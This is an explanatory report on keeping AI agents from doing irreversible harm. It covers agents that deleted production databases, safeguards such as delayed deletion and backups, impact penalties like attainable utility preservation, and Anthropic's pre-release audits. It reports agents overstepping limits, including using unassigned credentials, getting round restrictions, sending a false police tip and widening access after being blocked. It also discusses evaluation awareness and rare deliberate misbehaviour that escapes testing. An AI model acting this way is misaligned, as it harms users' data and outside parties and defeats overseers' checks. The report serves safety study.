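*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions other wipes, including one in which an agent dropped 87 tables after a schema warning and one in which an agent deleted a hosted database and its snapshots. Madden blames the tools more than the agents. That diagnosis suits Prisma, which makes database tools and published the post on its blog, but it fits Railway's API well, because the API handled an agent's request exactly as it would have handled one from a tested script. Still, the agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and a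 better API would not correct that tendency.

### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Effect at PocketOS | Effect at Replit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Railway refuses the request | The agent cannot change live records | More credentials to manage, and tasks that fail for lack of permission |
| Separate test and live systems | None, because the token reached both | The agent erases only test data | A second system to pay for and keep similar |
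| Delayed deletion | 48 hours to cancel | Little, because the disk was not deleted | Extra storage, and data that lingers when it should go |
| Independent backup | Recovery, minus recent changes | Recovery, minus recent changes | Storage, practice restores, and another copy to protect |
| Dry run | A warning that the volume is a live one | A list of the records at risk | Somebody or something has to check the output |
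| Rate limit | None, because one request was enough | Little | Slower bulk work |
| Human confirmation | A chance to refuse | A chance to refuse | Staff time and attention |

PocketOS already had a staging environment, but this did not protect it because one token gave access to both staging and production. Separating the two works only with least privilege, which limits each token to the access its task requires. Railway's newer connection for AI tools applies both separation and least privilege. The user logs in through a browser, chooses which projects the agent can access, and gives it a short-lived token that is not left on the disk. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that it cannot "go rogue" because the connection offers only predefined tools is too strong.

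Delayed deletion keeps data in place for a set period after a request to delete it. In a simplified version of the code that Abdelwahab has published, a request to delete a volume calculates a future deletion time and marks the volume as scheduled for deletion. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions through the API, including those of backups. The extra storage costs little, since a company that deletes 50 GB a day would pay to keep only about 100 GB more. The delay is a harder problem when someone needs to remove data quickly, such as a leaked password or personal details that a customer has asked the company to erase. For those cases, the company can keep a way to delete data immediately that only people can use.

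A backup is independent only if it survives the fault that destroys the original. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a fund with $124 billion in assets whose infrastructure Google Cloud deleted by mistake. The fund had replicated its systems across regions, but the deletion removed those copies too, and only a backup with a third party saved the data. On 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS incident, Google blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline. Customers whose only backups were at Railway probably could not have reached them that day, however well Railway protected those backups from agents.

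A dry run shows what a command would change without changing it. Railway's staged changes similarly show a user the difference between the old and new set-up before anything takes effect. Such previews are most useful when a program checks them, for instance by refusing any plan that touches a production volume, because people who read previews all day also get approval fatigue. A preview can become outdated if the system changes before the command runs. An agent that sends a request straight to an API, as at PocketOS, skips the preview unless the API requires one.

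Limits on spending and on the number of actions per hour do little against a single destructive request, but they work well when harm accumulates. Suppose an agent starts sending wrong invoices, and a clerk notices after two hours. A limit of 50 an hour would keep the number of wrong invoices to 100, when the agent could otherwise have sent thousands. The same limit would spread a legitimate mailing to 5,000 customers over more than four days, so the company would need a way to raise it for planned work.

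### Research on undo for agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people find it harder to check a model's code before it runs than to judge the result. They proposed letting the agent act and having a person validate the outcome afterwards. This is safe only if the person can reverse the action or the damage it can do is limited, so GoEX relies on undo and damage confinement.

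How an action can be undone depends on the tool. A database can hold a group of changes as a transaction, which the user either commits or discards, and version control can restore files. For an outside web service, GoEX uses a language model to work out the call that reverses the original one, such as deleting a message the agent has just posted. This last method is the weakest, because the model may get the reversal wrong and other people may have read the message before it is deleted. When an action cannot be reversed, GoEX uses damage confinement, which restricts the agent's permissions so that the worst outcome stays tolerable.

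Later work made undoing actions part of how agents solve problems. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of agents to repair faults in cloud systems under a rule called transactional no-regression, which requires them to undo any attempted repair that leaves the system in a worse state and try something else. On two benchmarks, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. The ability to undo mistakes improved performance as well as safety here, because it let the agents experiment.

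Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, found that taking a snapshot of the file system around an agent's actions added about 1.8 seconds per transaction, an overhead of 14.5%. Every rollback in the tests succeeded. The tests covered files inside a sandbox, where the software controls everything it has to restore.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays an agent's effects on outside systems, where possible, until the surrounding work is safe to commit. If the work fails after an effect has already reached the outside world, Atomix runs a compensating action. This may not fully undo the effect. For example, a refund returns a customer's money but doesn't restore the hotel room that someone else booked in the meantime.

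### Confirming only irreversible steps

A person can confirm actions that are still irreversible after a company has added delays and backups. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 1% of them are irreversible, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Confirming only the 100 irreversible actions would take 50 minutes a day, while confirming all 10,000 would take 83 hours, the full working time of more than ten people.

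That comparison assumes that the company can tell which actions are irreversible. Suppose an automatic sorter misses 5% of the irreversible actions and wrongly flags 2% of the reversible ones. The reviewers would then see 95 irreversible actions and 198 reversible ones, so about two-thirds of their reviews would be unnecessary. Suppose also 60 of the 100 irreversible actions are deletions, which the company could make reversible by delaying them.

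| Policy | Actions to review per day | Review time | Irreversible actions that skip review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every action | 10,000 | 83 hours | 0 |
| Confirm irreversible actions, perfect sorting | 100 | 50 minutes | 0 |
| Confirm irreversible actions, imperfect sorting | 293 | About 2 hours 25 minutes | 5 |
| The same sorter, with deletions delayed | 237 | About 2 hours | 2 |

The delay saves only about half an hour, because the sorter's false alarms take up most of the time. Its main benefit is that fewer irreversible actions go ahead without review.

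Reviewers also miss bad actions, which the last column does not account for. Anthropic's hired testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and did even worse after 50 or more prompts. One person confirming 293 actions in a row would be well past that point. The company could use the time it saves to review more slowly. At three minutes each, the 100 irreversible actions would take five hours, which two or three people could share. Each reviewer could then look up what a command affects instead of relying on the agent's description. An automatic filter such as auto mode could handle the remaining actions.

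### How often agents take irreversible actions

The assumed share of 1% is close to the only large field measurement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from late 2025 and early 2026, from customers who build their own products on Claude. Claude read each call in context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and estimated whether the action could be reversed. It classed 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, as irreversible; Anthropic gives the example of emailing a customer.

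With nearly a million calls, sampling error is tiny, so the accuracy of Claude's judgements matters much more. Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying records because of customer privacy, but they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Because irreversible actions are so rare, small classification errors change the estimate a lot. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible and missed 30% of the irreversible ones, the true share would be about 0.4%. If it raised no false alarms but missed half of the irreversible actions, the true share would be 1.6%. These error rates are illustrative, but they suggest that 0.8% is a rough figure.

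Claude also could not see the systems that received the calls. A request to delete a Railway volume would look the same the day before Railway extended its 48-hour delay as the day after, although only the later deletion could be undone. Claude could not tell real actions from simulated ones either, and Anthropic believes that many of the most alarming calls in the sample were security tests. A call that appeared to take effect at once may also have gone to a person for review in software that Anthropic does not run.

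The 0.8% figure is a share of calls, which makes irreversible actions look rarer than they are per task. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample, and a coding job can involve dozens of harmless file edits. If a task takes 50 calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of such tasks will include at least one irreversible action. These actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, like customer service, so some agents take them much more often than others. A company should count its own agents' irreversible actions before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

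Anthropic's researchers oppose rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that these add friction without necessarily adding safety. Their evidence comes from Claude Code, where new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Interruption is suited to problems that develop slowly, but it would not have saved the PocketOS database, which was deleted in nine seconds. There is still a good case for requiring approval or a delay where one fast action could do lasting damage.

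### What no backup restores

A backup can restore a company's own data, but it cannot change what someone outside the company has received, read or acted on. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several cases in which Claude models acted on real outside websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In some cases the models got past restrictions on outside systems, and in others they submitted sensitive forms when they should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

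The best-known case took place on 18 July. Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message the model sent, in which it claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

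Anthropic's instructions barred the model from buying anything, signing in to sites or opening new accounts, and from typing in personal details or sending anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms in general. A list of forbidden actions protects only against those its writer thought of, and this one, like Lemkin's code freeze, relied on the model to follow it. A technical rule that let the model read web pages but not send anything to them would have blocked the tip whatever the model intended. It would also have stopped Anthropic from testing how the model fills in forms on live sites. Anthropic could test this on copies of websites inside a sandbox, but it would have to build the copies and keep them up to date.

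The tip did little harm because it was caught by a spam filter that Anthropic did not control. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the message marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody had forwarded it to them. If the filter had let it through, a detective might have spent days on it or raised a family's hopes, and a correction from Anthropic would not have undone either.

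The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though by the dates it was 81 days, closer to three months. Offline monitoring cannot recall a message once it is sent, but faster monitoring would have let the police discard the tip before anyone could act on it. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic is also changing its training, because most of the cases involved what it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

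### How soon someone notices

A recovery window helps only if someone discovers the mistake before the window closes. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Car rental firms work at weekends and would have noticed missing reservations almost at once. An accounting firm that closed for the weekend might not have found out until Monday, after the window had closed.

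The tax table in the first section's example, which the finance team opens once a year, is harder to protect. If an agent deletes it on a random day and the company delays deletions by seven days, the chance that someone needs the table in that time is 7 in 365, or about 2%. Keeping backups for 30 days raises that to about 8%. To be sure of recovering the table, the company has to keep a copy for more than a year. Alternatively, someone who knows the data can review pending deletions each week, which takes less storage but fails if the reviewer also thinks the table looks abandoned.

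Undoing a mistake also gets harder as later work comes to depend on it. If an agent merges two customers' records and a clerk notices within the hour, the company can restore the earlier version. After a month, both customers may have placed orders under the merged record. Restoring the old database would erase all orders placed since the merge, so staff would have to separate the two customers' histories by hand.

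No list of dangerous commands can therefore show which actions are irreversible. Some researchers have instead tried to measure mathematically how many options an action removes. A company can start by estimating, for each kind of data, how long a mistake could go unnoticed and how long a usable copy survives. If a mistake could go unnoticed for longer than the copy survives, the company needs to keep backups longer or check the data more often.

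## Attainable utility preservation, a mathematical penalty for losing options

Backups, delayed deletion and confirmation steps change an agent's surroundings, while another approach changes how the agent chooses what to do, by penalising actions that remove options. This approach is attractive because nobody has to write a list of forbidden actions in advance, like the one Anthropic wrote for Claude Haiku 4.5.

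Attainable utility preservation comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its reward, a number that designers attach to good results. If they reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot has no reason to go round it. They could subtract points for broken vases, but they would also have to anticipate everything else the robot might damage, such as lamps and cats. Researchers therefore looked for a general penalty on irreversible change.

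### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared the vase with the eggs in an omelette. Breaking either is irreversible, but the robot can cross the room without breaking the vase, whereas making an omelette requires breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out both. With a penalty, the robot can still make the omelette, because the large reward can exceed the penalty for breaking the eggs, but it has no reason to break the vase for a shortcut that saves only a few seconds.

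The simplest penalty depends on whether the agent can get back to an earlier state, meaning a complete arrangement of its surroundings. This penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

D(s) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(Reach(b, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

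Here s is the current state and b is the baseline, for example the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The sum runs over all N possible states x. Reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. In some versions, Reach also shrinks with the number of steps needed. Taking the maximum with 0 means only losses count. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus D times a chosen weight.

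Suppose a room holds three vases, each intact or broken, and ignore everything else. At first the robot can reach all eight possible states. After breaking one vase it can reach only four, so D is 0.5. After breaking all three it can reach only one, so D is 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but each further broken vase adds less to it than the one before, which seems wrong if all three are equally valuable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could give more weight to the states people value.

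The exact calculation also requires computing how reachable each state is from every other. Twenty vases give about a million states and a trillion pairs of states, so the method is impractical outside toy environments.

### The formula

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. They started from the fact that designers often get a reward wrong and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed something the right goal needed. Nobody knows the right goal in advance, but an action that ruins the agent's prospects for many other goals has probably ruined them for that one too. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent this reward:

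R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × ( Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) )

- s is the current state, and a is the action under consideration.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- R(s, a) is the reward for the task itself.
- i numbers the auxiliary goals, which are other goals the agent could have had. Each has its own reward.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Later rewards count for slightly less.
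- Σᵢ adds up the results for all the auxiliary goals, and the vertical bars make every change positive, whether it is a loss or a gain.
- λ (lambda) is the penalty weight, which the designer chooses. It is zero or more.

The agent estimates how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals, but never pursues them. This estimate is called "attainable utility". Dividing by the second sum turns the penalty into a proportion, so the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter.

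Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel. The short route breaks a vase and the long route goes round it. Each route counts as a single action, and the robot has three auxiliary goals.

| | Do nothing | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Q for keeping flowers in the vase | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Q for sweeping the floor | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Q for getting back to the charger | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
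| Sum of changes from doing nothing | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Penalty before weighting (sum ÷ 2.5) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The short route scores 1 − 0.4λ and the long route 0.85 − 0.1λ. The scores are equal when λ is 0.15 ÷ 0.3, or 0.5. The robot breaks the vase when λ is below 0.5 and takes the detour when λ is between 0.5 and 8.5. Above 8.5, both routes score less than zero, so the robot stays where it is.

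Without the flowers goal, the short route would have both the higher task reward and the smaller penalty, because the detour takes the robot away from its charger. No weight would then make the robot choose the long route.

### Option value

Economists had already studied the value of keeping options open. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that anyone deciding whether to develop a natural area should count the value of being able to decide later with better information, because development cannot be undone.

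Suppose a dam is worth 60, and the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. The valley is worth 50 on average, so building looks better. But if a year's study would show which value is right, the owner could wait, then keep the valley if it is worth 100 and build the dam if it is worth nothing. Waiting is then worth (100 + 60) ÷ 2, or 80, on average. The 20 gained over building now is the option value of waiting, before subtracting any loss from the delay.

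In AUP, the designers' later correction has the same role as the study in Arrow and Fisher's argument. Turner and colleagues say that λ can loosely express how wrong the designers think the task reward might be. But somebody has to pick λ, whereas Arrow and Fisher's reasoning gives a way to calculate the value of the lost option. That value falls to zero if nobody will learn anything by waiting, while AUP still penalises the loss of options, even when everyone is certain that the result is worth it. The drawback of the economic method is that it needs the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and a designer who could supply those for every object in the room would have little need for a general penalty.

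### Experiments from 2019 and 2020

Turner and colleagues first tested AUP in five gridworlds, tiny worlds in which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. If it caused a particular side effect, the researchers deducted 2 points without showing the agent the deduction. They generated 30 auxiliary goals at random and set λ to 0.67. The AUP agent had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead.

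| Gridworld | Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the agent's own off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Passes | Fails | Passes |
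| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The comparison is weaker evidence against relative reachability than it appears. Relative reachability failed because of its baseline and because it counted only losses, and Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their choices on both points. AUP's results also depended on design details, since a version that learned without a model of the world failed the Correction test.

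The random goals worked surprisingly well. Five were enough in the crate test, which supports the idea that prospects for different goals tend to rise and fall together. The results were more sensitive to the penalty weight. With a weight above 1, the agent never reached its target square, because doing so ended the game and reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The robot fetching the parcel still worked with a weight of up to 8.5, so a weight that suits one environment may prevent an agent from completing its task in another.

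These gridworlds had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The paper warned that both penalties needed more research before anyone could use them at that scale.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents in the SafeLife environment to add or remove coloured cells. The task reward ignored fragile green patterns, and they measured how much each agent disturbed them. They used a single auxiliary goal, produced by a neural network that compressed each image from random play into one number.

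| SafeLife task | AUP's task reward against an agent with no penalty | AUP's side effects against the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Add grey cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Add grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Add grey cells while yellow ones keep appearing | 111% | 39% |

Each trial took about eight hours of GPU time, compared with six without the penalty. The results are encouraging given that nobody designed the auxiliary goal to protect green cells, but the agents in the table played the same levels they had trained on. Using four or eight auxiliary goals should have helped but did not, and the researchers could not explain why. High weights again stopped the agent from moving.

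### What counts as doing nothing

AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Comparing with the starting state would give an agent a reason to prevent every change. In Krakovna and colleagues' gridworld sushi bar, agents with that baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the comparison is with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may rescue a vase, collect its reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed, as in the Offset test.

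The step-by-step comparison avoids both problems, but it also removes the reward for cleaning up. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. The robot incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not reduce the penalty.

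The penalty also works only if doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a winding road, which would crash if it did nothing. The penalty would ignore coffee the car spilled on the way, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Experts could write a better default, such as following the road, though Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. An agent tidying a customer database can usually stop without harm, but one responsible for the nightly backups can't.

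### Useful changes and other people's losses

AUP counts gains as well as losses, so it also penalises improvements. If the database agent builds an index that speeds up every search, it can pursue many goals more effectively, and the penalty rises. Turner and colleagues accepted this because an agent that avoids being switched off also gains options. Supporting this choice, Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch test found that agents using the never-acted baseline disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but left it alone when the penalty counted every change.

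A designer can start with a high penalty weight λ and lower it until the agent does useful work. This is sensible if the useful action carries a smaller penalty than the harmful one, but nothing guarantees that. Lindner and colleagues add that where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences, the penalty cannot distinguish those consequences from real damage. The agent then either does nothing or is restrained too little. They argue that the measure needs some notion of which effects are bad, and this seems right.

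For office agents, the more serious gap is harm that leaves the agent's own options intact. The false tip to the Philadelphia police left Claude Haiku 4.5 as able to pursue other goals as before, and leaking a customer list would do the same. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorised, and in about half of those runs, outsiders could see at least one such change. In one task, the user asked for an email to be forwarded, but two emails fitted the description, and an agent sent one without asking which the user meant.

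Designers could add auxiliary goals that belong to other people, such as a customer's interest in privacy, so that a leak would raise the penalty. But they would have to think of privacy first, just as somebody had to think of the flowers. Random goals may protect a crate because many goals involve moving around the room, but there is much less reason to expect them to protect private information.

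### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied language-model agents' risky actions by evaluating finished models. The work that does build on AUP keeps the formula's structure more than its content.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, stays closest to the original. Nayebi ranks five objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, preserving attainable utility and, last, doing the task. The paper proves that an agent maximising them in that order accepts correction, and also proves a limit on the chance of failure when the estimates are slightly wrong. The difficulty is then in measuring each objective. Nayebi says that impact measures based on a model's activations work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text),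 but that agents working for hours will need richer training data.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the auxiliary goals with other AI models. Each overseer scores a proposed action and a cautious default, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. The weight adjusts itself after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate the user will accept, and η sets how fast the weight λ changes. If α and η are both 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean action lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level on average when one action in ten is a violation.

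One test of the method used text adventure games, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the player and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 overseeing matters such as honesty and fairness. In one game, a 10% target cut violations from 21.5% to 10.9% of actions, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, violations fell from 30% to 8.2%, and the player kept 76% of its reward. The default action in each scene was the one Sonnet rated as having the fewest violations, so the method had a safe choice that a real agent might not have. Sonnet also judged the results. In a coding test with a deliberately misbehaving agent, the method also kept violations near its targets but solved fewer tasks than an unrestricted agent.

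Overman and Bayati also compared the adjustable weight with ordinary AUP, which uses a fixed weight, in a gridworld where wildlife was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In the summer example, ordinary AUP did more harm than the adjustable method (88 against 61) and spent longer standing still. In winter, it visited fewer squares (19 against 36) but did much less harm (19 against 55). The adjustable method relaxes the penalty until harm reaches the target level. That is reasonable for minor rudeness in a game, but a company cannot let an AI delete its production database in order to find the right weight. Overman and Bayati accept that the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

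A simpler method is to penalise the specific harm directly. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do favours for one another at the expense of an absent team. Penalising those favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Part of the reduction in harm therefore came from the agents helping less, as happens with a high λ.

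Other researchers estimate directly whether someone could undo a tool call. *POLAR* (2026) looks for actions that would reverse or compensate for a call, and gives no credit for effects outside the system. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) instead lists 536 tools in five classes of reversibility. It puts deliberate messages to outsiders in the most restrictive class, even if the sender can delete them, which covers the harm AUP misses.

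They then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs. Their rules would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, compared with 18 under a rule that requires approval for every change. All 11 extra catches came from treating web requests as possible data leaks. Over 1,209 harmless runs, their rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the simpler rule.

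The labels are less reliable. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI model's help, only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the draft list, and most of the others were stricter. The list does at least put any call it doesn't cover into the most restrictive class.

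## Testing one model under varied conditions before release

A developer can test an agent for dangerous behaviour before giving it access to anything valuable, by placing it in many invented situations and watching what it does. In April 2026 Anthropic published a detailed assessment of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at software engineering and cybersecurity than its predecessors. Anthropic released the model only to a small group of customers.

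Anthropic described Mythos Preview in its system card, a long document of test results, as its best-aligned model to date but probably also its riskiest. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients can face more danger than a novice's because they go on harder climbs. A model that makes fewer mistakes gets harder work and less supervision, so each remaining mistake can do more damage.

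### How an automated audit works

In an automated audit, an investigator model tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test, and a judge model grades the transcripts. Anthropic wrote about 1,150 scenario descriptions, mostly by hand, and had two investigators pursue each one, for a total of about 2,300 sessions. A session can contain dozens of conversations, because the investigator can rewind and try a different approach.

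The investigator writes the model's standing instructions, plays the user and invents tools along with their results, so it can change one condition at a time. With the database agent from the first section, it could vary:

- **Role:** the agent assists a clerk, or runs the database alone.
- **Tools:** it can only read tables, or it can delete them.
- **Stakes:** the table holds old test data, or the only copy of the tax records.
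- **Apparent oversight:** a manager reviews every command, or nobody reads the logs.

An agent that deletes the table only when nobody reads the logs has a different problem from one that always deletes it. The judge scores each session on several dozen qualities, including deception, reckless use of tools and needless refusals. Without the score for refusals, an agent that refused all work would look very safe.

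One of the two investigators was a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced guardrails, and the other was Mythos Preview itself, which was better at eliciting bad behaviour. Each also served as judge. Anthropic found no sign that the models graded themselves leniently, and the comparisons between models were similar with either investigator.

Some sessions used real tools on isolated sandbox computers, with copies of Anthropic's internal code. Some also continued real staff sessions in which earlier models had behaved badly. Both methods make the audit more realistic, but the continued sessions cover only failures Anthropic already knew about, so they make a new model that fails in other situations look safer than it is.

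Petri is the public version of the audit, with fewer scenarios and entirely simulated users and tools. Anthropic used it to compare models from several companies, running 362 investigations on each model with investigators and judges from more than one developer. An early version of Mythos Preview scored best or close to best on the safety measures.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used Petri to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted unauthorised cyberattacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI switched off the model's cyber filters to see what it would attempt without them. This was safe because another model simulated every result and no attack ran. The drawback of full simulation is that the results are hard to keep realistic over a long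 session.

### Destructive actions in tests

Anthropic built a separate test for destructive actions, in which the model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects, under time pressure and with nobody to ask. Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of the simulated runs and was ineffective in another 0.5%, for example because it gave up without properly looking for a safe solution. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card's findings, gives failure rates of 0.8% for Mythos Preview, 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

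A second test started from real Claude Code sessions in which Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic cut each session just before the destructive act and let both models choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used.

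Both models were destructive less than half the time, even at points where a model had already gone wrong once. The same situation can end well or badly by chance, so one clean run of a scenario is weak evidence that the scenario is safe.

### Rates in training and internal use

Anthropic also used AI monitors to review records of the model's training and of its work for staff. The rates below have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable.

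| Behaviour | Rate found | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction to finish a task | Under 0.01% | Completions in monitored internal use |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% | Completions in monitored internal use |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% | Completions in monitored internal use |
| Putting confidential material on pages that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% | Completions in monitored internal use |
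| Clear cover-ups | Under 0.0001% | Claude Code transcripts |
| Gaining more access than intended after being blocked | About 0.2% | Training episodes |
| Trying to get past network limits | About 0.05% | Training episodes |
| Succeeding in getting past network limits | About 0.01% | Training episodes |

A completion is a single response from the model, and a long agent session can contain hundreds. If 0.01% of completions include an attempt to get round a restriction, and each session has 200 completions, about 2% of sessions would include at least one attempt. The share would be lower if the attempts cluster in a few sessions. The monitors miss some cases, so the true rates are probably higher than those in the table.

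Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, but it stopped similar evaluations for every user despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic then changed the training and found no clear cases of dishonesty or cover-ups in the final version.

The tests had not predicted these incidents. Anthropic had delayed staff use of the model as an agent for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen kinds of check. The team found no evidence of consistent hidden goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. Anthropic says this happened because its investigators struggle to simulate very long sessions, rare behaviour takes many transcripts to find, and a short deadline favours finding blatant problems. Its audits also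 failed to predict four later incidents in its own evaluations.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses.

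| Independent tests, no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures still possible per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | 0.26% | 2,600 |
| 2,300 | 0.13% | 1,300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first two rows match the size of Anthropic's audit. If the two sessions for each scenario always ended the same way, the 2,300 sessions would count as only 1,150 independent tests, and the bound would double.

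The bound also assumes that real use resembles the tests. Suppose 1% of real uses are day-long sessions of a kind that nobody tested, and the model fails in 10% of them. Even if it never fails elsewhere, it will fail about 1,000 times per million uses, and more short tests would not reveal any of those failures. Internal use helped Anthropic because it included both a large number of uses and long sessions. But the failures happened during real work, so a developer who relies on internal use needs backups and limited permissions in place first.

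A model could also misbehave deliberately, but so rarely that testers would probably miss it. A model that misbehaved once in 100,000 uses would have a 97% chance of passing 3,000 tests. Anthropic tested whether models could act at a chosen low rate by asking them to take a harmless action 1% of the time, over 4,000 samples. When Anthropic suggested a way to make random choices, Mythos Preview took the action 18 times, against a target of 40. It never took the action when it had to find its own method, and earlier Claude models did no better without help.

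### Why evaluation awareness weakens tests

A model that recognises it is being tested may change its behaviour, in which case the test reveals little about how it usually acts. This evaluation awareness is a problem even if the model has no plan to deceive. It may treat the scenario as a puzzle, for instance, or see no harm in deleting a database that it believes is imaginary.

How much this distorts the results depends on which scenarios raise the suspicion. Suppose an agent takes a destructive shortcut in 2% of real cases and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a random 29% of transcripts, the audit will measure 1.4%, a modest error. If it suspects a test in 95% of the scenarios that offer a chance to do serious harm, the audit will measure 0.1% in those scenarios, a twentieth of the true rate.

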